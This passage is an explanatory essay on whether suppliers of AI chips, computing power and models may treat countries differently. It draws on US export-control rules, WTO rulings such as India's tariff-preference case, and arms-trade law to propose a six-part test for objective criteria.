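# Objective Criteria for Treating Countries Differently in Access to AI and in Export Terms

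## What is being supplied, and who decides which countries get it

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips that very few companies can make. A handful of governments and companies decide who may buy those chips, rent time on them, or use the models trained on them, and they treat countries differently. In late 2026, a buyer in Japan could generally import Nvidia's most powerful AI chips without US government permission. A buyer in the United Arab Emirates could do so only if it was on an approved list, and a buyer in China needed a licence that the US government might refuse.

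The debate over objective criteria is about what can justify giving countries different access to AI or different export terms. The supplier is the state or company that controls an AI chip, computing service or model and decides who gets it. The recipient is the country whose government, companies or residents seek access. Some people think a supplier that favours one recipient country over another owes both a reason they can check, such as a measured risk or need. Others think the supplier owes them identical treatment, and still others think it owes them nothing.

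### Chips, rented computing power, weights and online use

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's flagship sold for $34,000 in 2022. A buyer that physically holds the chip can run anything on it or resell it.

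A customer who cannot get chips, or does not want to own them, can rent computing power in someone else's data centre. This is one form of remote access, which means using distant chips, or a model over the internet, without possessing either. The hardware never crosses the customer's border, so a rule based only on where chips go can miss this use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most US export controls. To address this gap, it began in November 2026 to require a licence for chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

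Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds them can run and alter the model, and the developer has no practical way to take them back. Some developers publish their weights anyway, usually under a licence. The terms for Meta's Llama models, for example, rule out most military uses (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The US government created an export classification for certain weights in January 2025. It announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule containing the classification, and deleted the classification in November 2026.

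Most people use AI in the fourth form, over the internet. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer sees only the answers. The provider can filter, slow down or end the service for one customer or for a whole country.

These forms differ in how long the supplier stays in control. A supplier that sells chips or releases model weights gives up most of its control once they are delivered, while one that rents out computing power or answers queries can stop at short notice. Suppliers that can cut a customer off at the first sign of trouble should have less security reason to refuse that customer at the outset. The risk of being cut off also gives customers a reason to prefer chips and weights to subscriptions.

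### Why so few suppliers hold so much

Nvidia's designs accounted for more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all have their chips made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly every leading AI chip. Three firms, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Any of these firms, or a government with power over one of them, can hold up the whole supply chain.

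The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its capacity for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. New factories take years to build, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast anyone can add computing power. Even a chip company with no interest in foreign policy therefore has more orders than chips and must put some customers ahead of others.

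Each country's share of AI computing power depends on what one counts. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that the United States had received 72% of all AI computing power delivered since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. A year earlier, Abecassis and colleagues gave 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, but they used a survey of large AI supercomputers, so the lower figure for China in 2026 is not evidence that its share fell.

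Ownership is separate from location. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of their data centres are abroad. Location and ownership also don't determine who uses the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers reach many of these systems remotely through the cloud, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they train on. A country with hardly any chips can therefore still have plenty of computing power, but on terms set by others.

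Abecassis and colleagues say such countries must choose between dependency and weakness. The countries can adopt American or Chinese systems and risk the supplier withholding, degrading or overpricing them, or they can hold back and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues argue in the memo for a joint project among middle powers, which gives them a reason to make both options look bad, but the risk they describe follows fairly directly from the numbers above.

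### Ways of treating countries differently

Outright refusal is the bluntest instrument. More often the supplier says yes to everyone in principle and varies the rest.

US policy on chips for China combines several of the methods. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed licence applications for certain advanced chips with a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review under conditions published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The conditions include a limit on quantity, under which a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers so that nobody on a US restricted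 list can use the chips remotely, and the seller must show that production for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

Suppliers can also sell a weaker version. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, with less computing power than its flagship. Suppliers can also delay access. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that countries importing closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, tend to be several months behind the frontier. Finally, suppliers can vary the terms of access, meaning whatever a recipient must pay, promise or accept in return, from the price per chip to a duty to admit inspectors.

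A comparison between countries has to cover all of these. If a company waits a year for a licence that its rival got in a month, the delay amounts to a refusal, and a cap that is generous for a small buyer can severely restrict a large one.

### Governments and companies

Two kinds of supplier can restrict a recipient's access to an AI system, and their restrictions are cumulative. One is a government, which acts through export control, a law that requires its permission before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign destination or person. The United States applies its law to many chips that never enter the country, on the ground that their makers use American technology. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Thailand can therefore need permission from a bureau in Washington. Other governments have some of the same power, and several US allies control exports of chipmaking machines.

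A company decides by contract whom it supplies, and it can add to its government's restrictions but cannot lawfully relax them. It can decline a customer, leave a country off its list of supported places, or keep its strongest model for people it has vetted. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and it and Anthropic, another American developer, now run separate tiers of access for cybersecurity specialists.

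It can be hard to tell from outside whether a government or a company has decided to restrict access. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from two new models, the company shut out all its customers because it could not readily separate foreigners from Americans. Microsoft has promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services there. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence institute RUSI asks of both governments and companies who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. The European Union's AI Office bases its demands to inspect models on a published law, while the White House, RUSI notes, uses a classified threshold to pick the models it asks to see before release.

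### How an export licence works

US export law is the system that matters most here. BIS's *Part 738* lays out the sequence an exporter must follow.

The exporter first classifies the item using BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. The most powerful AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, which lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X where the two meet means that the shipment needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions, and each X needs its own. If one is missing, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials review the application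 under the policy for that reason and country.

BIS gives the example of a hypothetical item worth $10,000 being exported to Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and Chad has an X only for national security, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit is $5,000. Another exception covers certain shipments to countries in BIS's Country Group B, which includes Chad, so the exporter may not need a licence if the shipment meets the other conditions. Separate rules about the buyer and the intended use apply whatever the country.

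Much of the distinction between countries thus depends on the country groups. BIS's *Country guidance* explains what each group stands for, and BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists the countries in each.

| Group | Basis for inclusion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Membership of one of four international export-control clubs, for conventional arms, missiles, chemical and biological items, and nuclear goods | Germany, Japan, Argentina |
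| A:5 and A:6 | Eligibility for Strategic Trade Authorization, a broad licence exception | South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| B | Eligibility for several lesser exceptions | Chad, Kenya, Brazil |
| D:1 to D:4 | US concern over national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile technology | Vietnam, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo | China, Russia, Haiti |
| E | Support for terrorism, or a unilateral US embargo | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |

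A country can be in several groups at once; Israel is in A, B and D. D:5 now matters most for AI, because BIS applies its chip rules to companies headquartered in a D:5 country even when they operate elsewhere. BIS copies the members of D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and where the two differ, the State Department's list prevails. The State Department drew up that list to govern arms sales, so D:5 includes Haiti as well as China, which has the world's second-largest stock of AI computing power.

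For the strongest AI chips, the country groups have mattered more than the chart. By mid-2026 the regulations still required a licence for every destination, but BIS had announced that it would enforce the requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The written rules therefore treated Japan and Kazakhstan alike, although BIS treated them differently in enforcement. In November BIS wrote the requirement for the three D groups back into the rules and added five countries where it feared diversion, the transfer of a controlled item after export to someone not authorised to have it.

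Countries also move between groups. In 2019 BIS moved Venezuela from B to D:1, which made it ineligible for several licence exceptions and brought stricter review of licence applications (Federal Register, 2019). *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved that country from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in July 2026. Under the old grouping, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati trade fair.

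Under the upgrade, only approved recipients get advanced chips without a licence. They are Emirati government agencies, certain American AI companies and their local subsidiaries, and two AI companies based in the Emirates. Those two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Other firms can ask for approval, and BIS will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, including the firm's record of compliance.

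### Same risk, different treatment

Suppose two invented countries, Osterra and Valdune, each want 20,000 AI chips for a national data centre. They have the same export-control laws and equally competent customs officers. Both admit the supplying country's inspectors, and neither has ever let a controlled item reach a third country. Osterra may buy freely, while Valdune waits nine months for a licence that covers 5,000 chips. The supplying country's officials concede that the risk is the same, but Osterra's state investment fund has invested heavily in their economy and Valdune's has not.

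Whether Valdune has a fair complaint depends on which of three claims one accepts. Each can be about law, morality or what is wise.

One claim is that suppliers must treat all countries alike, which would leave no room for pretexts for unequal treatment. Valdune would then have a valid complaint about getting less than Osterra, but so would a country whose officials routinely smuggle chips. The rule is also hard to apply when chips are scarce, even among trustworthy countries, because a supplier must still choose between equal shares per country, per person or per order, and each choice favours some countries over others.

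The view at the other extreme is that suppliers may treat countries differently as they please, because the chips are theirs and states have always been more generous to friends. On this view, Valdune has missed out on a favour, and nobody owes it an explanation. A supplier that believes this may still publish criteria, because exporters like predictability, but it can drop them whenever they become inconvenient.

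An intermediate position is that suppliers may treat countries differently, but only on objective criteria. Under the objective-criteria test, a difference in treatment must rest on a stated, measurable criterion that serves a stated purpose, and the better treatment must be open to every country that meets the criterion. Countries are similarly situated when they are alike in the respect that matters to that purpose. If the supplier restricts chips to prevent diversion, Osterra and Valdune are similarly situated, so treating them differently fails the test. The supplier could pass by refusing both, so the test entitles Valdune to the same treatment as Osterra but not to chips.

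A determined supplier could also get around the middle claim by stating a different purpose. It could announce that it rewards investment and set a threshold in dollars. That criterion is measurable and formally open to all, and Osterra and Valdune are no longer alike under it. The middle claim therefore constrains suppliers very little unless it also limits which purposes count.

The Emirati upgrade shows this difficulty. BIS cited the country's working system of trade controls and the American export-control officer stationed there, both of which concern diversion and which any other country could try to match. It also cited the Emirates' help in the US military's Operation Epic Fury and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. These reasons concern alliance and money, and a poorer country with equally good customs controls could not offer the same.

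## The test itself: when is a difference between countries objective?

In 2002 India brought a complaint much like Valdune's against the European Union, and it won. The EU was charging twelve other developing countries lower tariffs than it charged India. India took the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties between states and rules on disputes under them. The WTO's judges had to decide when treating countries differently counts as discrimination, and their 2004 ruling is about as close as the law comes to defining the objective-criteria test. The ruling concerned tariffs, and whether any law puts a similar duty on AI suppliers is a separate question. But a supplier of chips or models could adopt the same reasoning.

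### Tariff cuts for twelve countries

Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a WTO member must give every other member the best treatment it gives to any country. The rule is Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that is now part of WTO law. Read strictly, it would stop a rich country from lowering its tariffs for poor countries alone. In 1971, the treaty's members waived Article I for ten years so that developed countries could set up the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), under which they charge lower tariffs on goods from developing countries and ask for no tariff cuts in return (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The members made this permission permanent in GATT's *Differential and More Favourable Treatment, Reciprocity and Fuller Participation of Developing Countries* (1979), known as the Enabling Clause.

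Paragraph 1 of the Enabling Clause lets members favour developing countries "notwithstanding" Article I. Paragraph 2(a) applies this to tariff cuts made in accordance with the GSP. Footnote 3 to that paragraph describes the GSP as "generalized, non-reciprocal and non discriminatory preferences beneficial to the developing countries". Paragraph 3(c) requires developed countries to design their preferences to "respond positively to the development, financial and trade needs of developing countries". The text does not define "non discriminatory".

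*European Communities* (2004), the report of the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard the final appeal, describes the EU's scheme. All the developing countries in the scheme got general tariff cuts. The EU gave extra cuts to the least developed countries and to countries that met certain labour or environmental standards. It also had "Drug Arrangements" for Bolivia, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Panama, Peru and Venezuela. These twelve paid no duty on some products for which India paid the full duty, and on others for which India paid a reduced one.

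Eleven of the twelve are in Latin America. The regulation of December 2001 added Pakistan, three months after the September 11 attacks had made it an important Western ally. The EU gave the same reason for all twelve: growing and trafficking drugs were major economic activities there, and people would give them up only if they had something legal to do instead.

### Why "non-discriminatory" did not mean identical

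India cited the dictionary meaning of "discriminate" as making a distinction, and argued that a non-discriminatory scheme therefore gives every country in it the same tariff. The EU cited another dictionary meaning, making an unjust distinction, and argued that treating different situations differently is not unjust. The panel that first heard the case sided with India, holding that developed countries must give identical preferences to all developing countries, apart from extra help for the least developed and caps on imports from especially competitive exporters.

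The Appellate Body reversed this. It reasoned that both definitions are ordinary usage, so the word alone could not settle the matter. Under either definition, though, treating similarly situated countries differently is discriminatory. India and the EU disagreed only about what makes countries similarly situated. India thought belonging to the scheme was enough, while the EU thought the countries also had to have similar development needs.

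The Appellate Body looked for the answer in paragraph 3(c), which refers to the "needs of developing countries" without adding "all" or "each". India itself accepted that these needs change over time, and the Appellate Body called it "simply unrealistic" to assume that all developing countries would advance in lockstep. If preferences must respond to needs that differ between countries, the preferences may differ too.

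India objected that developing countries had agreed to let rich countries favour them as a group, but had never given up their most-favoured-nation rights against one another. It also argued that paragraph 2(d) of the Enabling Clause, which expressly allows special treatment for the least developed countries, would be pointless if paragraph 2(a) already allowed distinctions by need. The Appellate Body answered that a developing country could not invoke its most-favoured-nation rights against a scheme that met the Enabling Clause's conditions. It said paragraph 2(d) still has a use, because it spares a developed country from having to prove that favouring the least developed is non-discriminatory.

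The panel had also feared that any distinction would bring back the old "special" preferences, which European states gave mostly to their former colonies. The Appellate Body thought that the word "generalized" and the Clause's other conditions gave enough protection against this. That seems optimistic, since the EU had just drawn up a list of twelve favoured countries under those conditions. India's reading was also much easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether two tariffs are equal, whereas comparing two countries' needs takes data and judgement. But under India's reading the EU could not have given more help to a country with a larger problem, unless that country was among the least developed.

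### What makes a need objective

The Appellate Body allowed differences based on need, but only if the need is a development, financial or trade need. The need must be assessed by an "objective standard", so a claim by the country giving or receiving the preference is not enough. The Appellate Body suggested that broad recognition of the need in the WTO Agreement or in instruments adopted by international organisations "could serve" as such a standard.

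There must also be a sufficient connection between the tariff cut and the likelihood of relieving the need, so a need that tariffs cannot effectively address does not justify a tariff cut. The extra preferences must not put unjustifiable burdens on other members, and every country in the scheme that shares the need must be able to get them.

The Appellate Body's standard is better at excluding invented needs than at preventing favouritism, because recognition by an international organisation can show that a kind of need is real but not which countries have it or how badly. UN conventions and resolutions recognise that drug production harms developing countries. To choose twelve countries, the EU would also have needed a measure, such as the area planted with coca or the share of farm income that depended on it, and a threshold. International organisations also recognise many needs, so a government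 that wants to favour a particular country can usually find a resolution to cite.

### Why the closed list failed

The EU won the argument about the meaning of "non-discriminatory" but lost the case. India had to raise the Enabling Clause, and the EU had to prove that the Drug Arrangements met its conditions. In particular, the EU had to show that the tariff cuts were open to every country in the scheme that the drug problem affected in a similar way.

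It could not, because the regulation listed the twelve countries in an annex, and the EU conceded that adding a thirteenth would take an amendment. The regulation gave no criteria for choosing the twelve. When India asked for them, the EU replied that they were "not contained in a public document". An explanatory memorandum from the European Commission, the EU's executive, described the drug benefits as given "without any prerequisite". A country would also have kept its benefits until the scheme expired, even if its drug problem ended or the tariff cuts turned out to have no effect on the problem.

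The EU could evidently have published criteria and an application procedure for the Drug Arrangements, since the same regulation did so for the labour and environmental preferences. The EU had also asked the other WTO members for a waiver for the Drug Arrangements on the ground that they were available only to twelve countries. That request made it awkward for the EU to argue in the dispute that all developing countries were potential beneficiaries.

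The WTO judges did not decide whether the drug problem was a development need, or whether tariff cuts would relieve it. They said they had no basis for determining whether the criteria were discriminatory, because there were none. The twelve countries may have been the worst affected, but nobody could check. The ruling also left open whether a developed country may exclude a developing country from its scheme altogether, and whether it may withdraw benefits from a country already in it.

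### How the EU rebuilt its scheme

In 2005 the EU replaced the Drug Arrangements with a programme called GSP+, which gives extra tariff cuts to any country in the scheme that meets published conditions. The conditions include ratifying a list of international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance, and being economically "vulnerable", which the EU defined with two numbers.

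One number measures how narrow a country's exports are. Under the EU's 2012 regulation, a country's seven largest categories of goods had to make up more than 75% of the value of its covered exports to the EU, averaged over three years. The other number is the country's share of everything the EU imports under the scheme. That share had to stay below a ceiling, which was 1% in 2005, 2% under the 2012 regulation and 7.4% by 2021. The EU raised the ceiling partly because larger exporters had left the scheme, which increased the remaining countries' shares.

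Eleven of the twelve drug countries were among the first fifteen members of GSP+. The twelfth, Pakistan, was excluded because its exports were above the 1% ceiling. After devastating floods there in 2010, EU leaders promised to make it eligible. The EU raised the ceiling to 2%, and Pakistan joined in 2014. Bangladesh is in a similar position now. It is due to leave the UN's list of least developed countries, whose exports enter the EU duty-free, and it would not count as vulnerable under the existing definition. According to GSP Hub, an information service on the scheme, the EU's reform proposal dropped the import ceiling, which would make Bangladesh eligible.

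The new rules, the European Union's *applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. According to their preamble, the EU eased the definition of vulnerability so that more countries can join GSP+ when they leave the least developed group. That purpose is respectable, and the change helps any country in the same position, including Laos and Nepal. Still, the history shows that a government can move a published threshold when it wants a particular country on the other side of it.

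According to the European Commission's *New Generalised Scheme of Preferences approved for application in 2027* (2026), the new scheme will cover 65 countries. A country outside the least developed group loses the basic tariff cuts once the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three years in a row. Because the World Bank does not run the scheme, relying on its classification makes it harder for the EU to adjust the result for a friendly country.

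GSP+ now has explicit rules for admitting and removing countries. A country applies in writing, with a plan for putting the conventions into practice, and the European Union visits it at least once every three years to check on progress. If the Commission has a reasonable doubt that a country is keeping its promises, it must publish its grounds and give the country, which bears the burden of proof, up to three months to respond. The Commission then has three months to decide, and a withdrawal takes effect six months after the Commission adopts it. When the reasons for a withdrawal no longer apply, the Commission can restore the benefits. Sri Lanka, for example, lost GSP+ in 2010 over its human rights record and regained it in 2017.

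The Brussels Times' *Developing nations gained €60 billion in EU trade, watchdogs question standards* (2026) lists the current members as Bolivia, Cabo Verde, Kyrgyzstan, Mongolia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Uzbekistan. Only two were on the old drug list. All eight must apply again under the new rules to stay in after 2028.

One new condition fits the scheme less well. From 2027 the EU may suspend a country's tariff cuts if, after at least twelve months of talks, that country persistently fails to take back its own citizens who are in Europe illegally. The condition is reasonably objective, since it applies to every country in the scheme and the Commission must rely on data about returns. The EU cites a UN development goal on orderly migration and states' duty under customary law to readmit their nationals, which is the kind of international recognition the Appellate Body asked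 for. But the tariff cuts exist to reduce poverty, and sending migrants home serves European domestic policy. No WTO ruling has settled whether a developed country may withdraw preferences on such a ground.

### Does the difference fit the aim?

Tariff preferences are a special case because their purpose is to favour some countries. A more general rule is in GATT Article XX, which lets members depart from the treaty's ordinary duties for listed aims such as protecting public morals, health or exhaustible natural resources. (The exception for essential security interests is in a separate article.) Under the opening clause of Article XX, a member may not pursue these aims through "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail". In the tariff case, India cited this wording to argue that the drafters would have written "unjustifiable" in footnote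 3 too if they had wanted a government's reasons to matter there.

The Appellate Body applied the clause in 1998 to a United States ban on shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles. In practice, the ban required exporting countries to make their boats use an American device that lets turtles out of the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. American officials required every country to adopt essentially the same rules as the United States, whatever the conditions in its waters. They turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the boat came from a country without certification. They gave countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt, and the complainants about four months. Countries that failed to get certification had no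 hearing, written reasons or appeal. The United States then agreed to accept any programme of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

In a 2014 case about seals, the clause worked more as a test of whether a difference in treatment fit the purpose of the rule. The EU had banned seal products because Europeans objected to the cruelty of seal hunting, but it made an exception for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the exception, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not. The Appellate Body asked whether this difference could be reconciled with the aim of the ban, or was rationally related to it, and treated that as one of the most important factors in deciding whether discrimination is justified. The EU could not show such a connection, since an Inuit hunt can cause a seal just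 as much pain. The exception protected Inuit livelihoods, which is a good purpose but was not the reason for the ban. The EU had also defined the exception loosely and done more to help Greenland's Inuit use it than Canada's.

### Assessing arms exports

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is closer in subject to export controls on chips. It covers conventional weapons from tanks to rifles. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 5 requires states to implement the treaty in a "consistent, objective and non-discriminatory manner". Article 7 requires an exporting state, before it allows a sale, to assess in an objective and non-discriminatory way whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether the buyer could use them for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, for terrorism or for organised crime. The state must also consider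 whether safeguards agreed with the buyer would reduce the danger, and must refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains.

Unlike GSP+, the Arms Trade Treaty has no numerical thresholds. Its drafters did not define "overriding" or set up an international inspectorate to review governments' assessments. National courts sometimes review them, as the English Court of Appeal did in 2019 over British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, but each court rules only on its own government. Two honest governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer. The treaty requires each government to ask the same questions about every buyer, including allies. This standard is weaker than the WTO's, but it may be more realistic for risks that nobody can express as a percentage.

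### A working test

These cases suggest six things to ask about any rule that treats countries differently.

1. What is the difference for? The supplier should state a purpose precise enough for an outsider to judge whether the rule serves it. "Preventing diversion" is precise enough, but "the national interest" is not.
2. Is the criterion linked to that purpose? The EU failed here with its seal exception. BIS has a similar problem when it uses a list of arms embargoes to control AI chips, because the embargo on Haiti tells it little about whether Haitian buyers would pass chips on.
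3. Can every country that meets the criterion get the same treatment? A list of names does not pass unless the names follow from a rule.
4. Can others check the evidence? They need at least the criterion, the kind of data behind it and the reasons for each decision.
5. Do countries with the same facts get the same result? This includes timing, as the shrimp case shows, along with quantities and conditions.
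6. Can a country get in by meeting the criterion, and does it drop out when it stops meeting it?

The test's weak point is still the stated purpose. Under both the Enabling Clause and Article XX, WTO members agreed on the acceptable purposes in advance, so a government cannot add its own. Nobody has drawn up a list of acceptable purposes for AI, so a supplier that openly rewards investment can pass all six steps.

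Secrecy is another difficulty, since a supplier may know from intelligence sources that a certain ministry resells chips but be unable to say how it knows. It must still publish its criteria. The EU lost because nobody outside could see what it had measured. A government can avoid this by publishing each criterion and each country's result while withholding the raw intelligence. An excluded country then knows which criterion it failed and can produce its own evidence, although it still has to take part of the case against it on trust.

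### The test applied to AI chips

Suppose the country supplying Osterra and Valdune wants to stop its chips from reaching buyers it has barred, and writes this rule. Any country may import up to 30,000 advanced chips a year without individual licences if its law makes unauthorised re-export a crime and inspectors can find at least 98% of a random sample of 300 chips already delivered. The supplier publishes the results every January. A country that fails gets the inspectors' report and can try again the next year. Osterra and Valdune have the same laws and equally clean records, so both can buy the 20,000 chips they want if they pass inspection.

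Now suppose the supplier announces the same purpose and the same 30,000 chips but reserves the chips for "trusted technology partners" listed in an annex. Officials say that partners have reliable export controls and deep economic ties with the supplying country, but they classify the assessments. Osterra is on the list and Valdune is not.

| Question | Inspection rule | Partner list |
|---|---|---|
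| What is the difference for? | Preventing diversion | Officially diversion, but economic ties also count |
| Is the criterion linked to it? | Yes: missing chips are direct evidence | Partly: investment does not keep chips in place |
| Can every country that qualifies get it? | Yes | No: only the countries in the annex |
| Can others check the evidence? | Yes: published results and a report | No: classified |
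| Same facts, same result? | Yes, within the limits of sampling | No: Valdune matches Osterra on controls |
| A way in and out? | A new inspection every year | Only if officials amend the annex |

Even under the inspection rule, two countries with the same losses can get different results by chance. Suppose that 1% of the chips in each country have gone missing. With a sample of 300 chips, each country passes about 97% of the time, and the two get opposite results about one time in sixteen. If the supplier saves money by sampling only 50 chips, they get opposite results about one time in six. The smaller sample also catches fewer offenders. A country that has lost 4% of its chips would pass about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for the larger sample. A supplier that wants countries with similar losses to get similar results therefore has to pay for enough inspections.

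### Neutral wording with one country in mind

A rule can single out a country without naming it. In a 1904 agreement with Switzerland, Germany lowered its duty on large dappled or brown mountain cattle if they were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month a year grazing above 800 metres. Any country could claim the lower rate, but Denmark, whose highest hill is about 170 metres, could not have qualified with cattle raised at home.

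A rule that affects only one or two countries can still be objective. The EU's new tariff scheme has an automatic brake on rice imports. If a country that normally supplies more than 6% of the EU's rice imports exceeds its ten-year average by over 45%, normal tariffs return at once, and a quota follows the next year. The brake currently applies only to Cambodia, at about 313,000 tonnes, and Myanmar, at about 249,000. It is meant to protect European rice growers from import surges, and only these two countries supply enough to cause one. One can object to protecting European farmers in a scheme meant for poor countries, but the formula matches its aim. Similarly, a rule against countries caught smuggling chips would be fair even if only one country had ever been caught.

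A better test is to remove a detail and see whether the rule still serves its purpose. Without the 800-metre pasture requirement, the German tariff would have worked just as well as a tariff on cattle, and more countries would have qualified. Whether an outsider could ever meet the criterion also matters. A country can pass a re-export law within a year or two, but it cannot acquire mountains or sign an agreement before a date that has already passed. A threshold that officials set just after seeing every country's figures also deserves more suspicion than one taken from an outside body such as the World Bank.

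If BIS published a criterion requiring $1 trillion of investment, matching the Emirati figure, every country could formally qualify, but only about twenty economies produce that much in a year.

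## Does any law require equal treatment?

The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to. The case included a challenge to the trade embargo that the United States imposed on Nicaragua in 1985, which the court found unlawful only because it breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce. A country that claims a legal right to buy AI chips on equal terms therefore has to identify a treaty or other specific obligation that binds the supplying state.

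For most states, those promises are in the GATT and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both agreements bind the WTO's members, which include the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but they don't bind companies.

### Chips as goods

The most-favoured-nation rule in GATT Article I covers rules and formalities for exports as well as import tariffs. If a WTO member gives an advantage to goods "destined for" one country, it must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods destined for every other member. An Nvidia chip is the same product whether it goes to Japan or Vietnam, so a rule that lets only one of them buy it without a licence is a breach unless an exception applies.

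Article XI bans almost all export restrictions other than taxes and charges, including those imposed through licences. A government that refused chips to every country would satisfy Article I but still break Article XI. Informal pressure on companies can also count as a restriction. In the 1980s Japan's trade ministry monitored the export prices of Japanese chipmakers and urged them not to sell below cost. The guidance had no legal force, but in 1988 a GATT panel found that it worked as an export restriction and broke Article XI.

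It is less clear how these rules apply to a chip that needs an American licence to be shipped from Taiwan to Thailand. The chip does not ship from American territory, so the United States could argue that it has not restricted an "exportation". A recipient country could answer that refusing the licence stops the sale just as effectively.

The most-favoured-nation rule is also stricter than the objective-criteria test. Belgium once put a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family allowances met Belgian requirements. Any country could have adopted such allowances. Norway and Denmark complained, and in 1952 a GATT panel found that Belgium had to give the exemption to every member, whatever its family policy. The Appellate Body was less strict in the seal case, accepting that members may attach conditions to an advantage if they do not worsen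 the competitive position of like products from some members. Even so, the inspection rule imagined earlier for Osterra and Valdune might well break Article I, because identical chips would be treated differently depending on what the importing country had done. In that case, even a supplier with perfectly objective criteria would need an exception.

### Weights and online use

WTO members have argued since 1998 over whether things sent electronically are goods or services. Rented computing power and chatbots look like services. WTO judges treated online gambling as a service in 2005 and did the same for the electronic distribution of music in 2009. Model weights are harder to classify, because they cross the border as a good when shipped on a disk, but a download of the same file could be a good, a service or a licence to use intellectual property.

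The case law on intangible things is little help. In a dispute over aircraft subsidies, a panel decided that patents and data rights could not be "goods" under the subsidy rules because they are intangible. The trade lawyers Shang and Du point out in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that the Appellate Body rejected that ruling in 2019.

The classification matters because the GATS protects customers much less than the GATT does. GATS Article II requires a member to treat the services and service suppliers of every other member at least as well as those of any other country. It protects foreign sellers, not the customers in Valdune who would be harmed if a government ordered its developers to cut Valdune off. The GATS also has no general ban on export restrictions. Shang and Du list Article II among the rules that sanctions on AI services might break. That is right for an import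 ban, such as one on the Chinese app TikTok, but doubtful for a refusal to supply. China's complaint about US chip controls cites GATS Article VI, on domestic regulation, but not Article II.

A country therefore has its best legal claim when it wants to buy chips, and a much weaker one when it wants to rent them or use a model online. For someone worried about security, this is backwards, because rented and online access are the easiest to cut off.

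### The security exceptions, clause by clause

GATT Article XXI contains the security exception, and GATS Article XIV *bis* repeats it for services with small changes.

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A supplier could rely on this to keep secret the assessment it used to distinguish between two countries.

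Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", as long as the action fits one of three headings:

- (i) It relates to fissionable materials, the raw materials of nuclear weapons.
- (ii) It relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. In the GATS, this heading covers services that provision a military establishment.
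- (iii) The member takes it in time of war or other "emergency in international relations".

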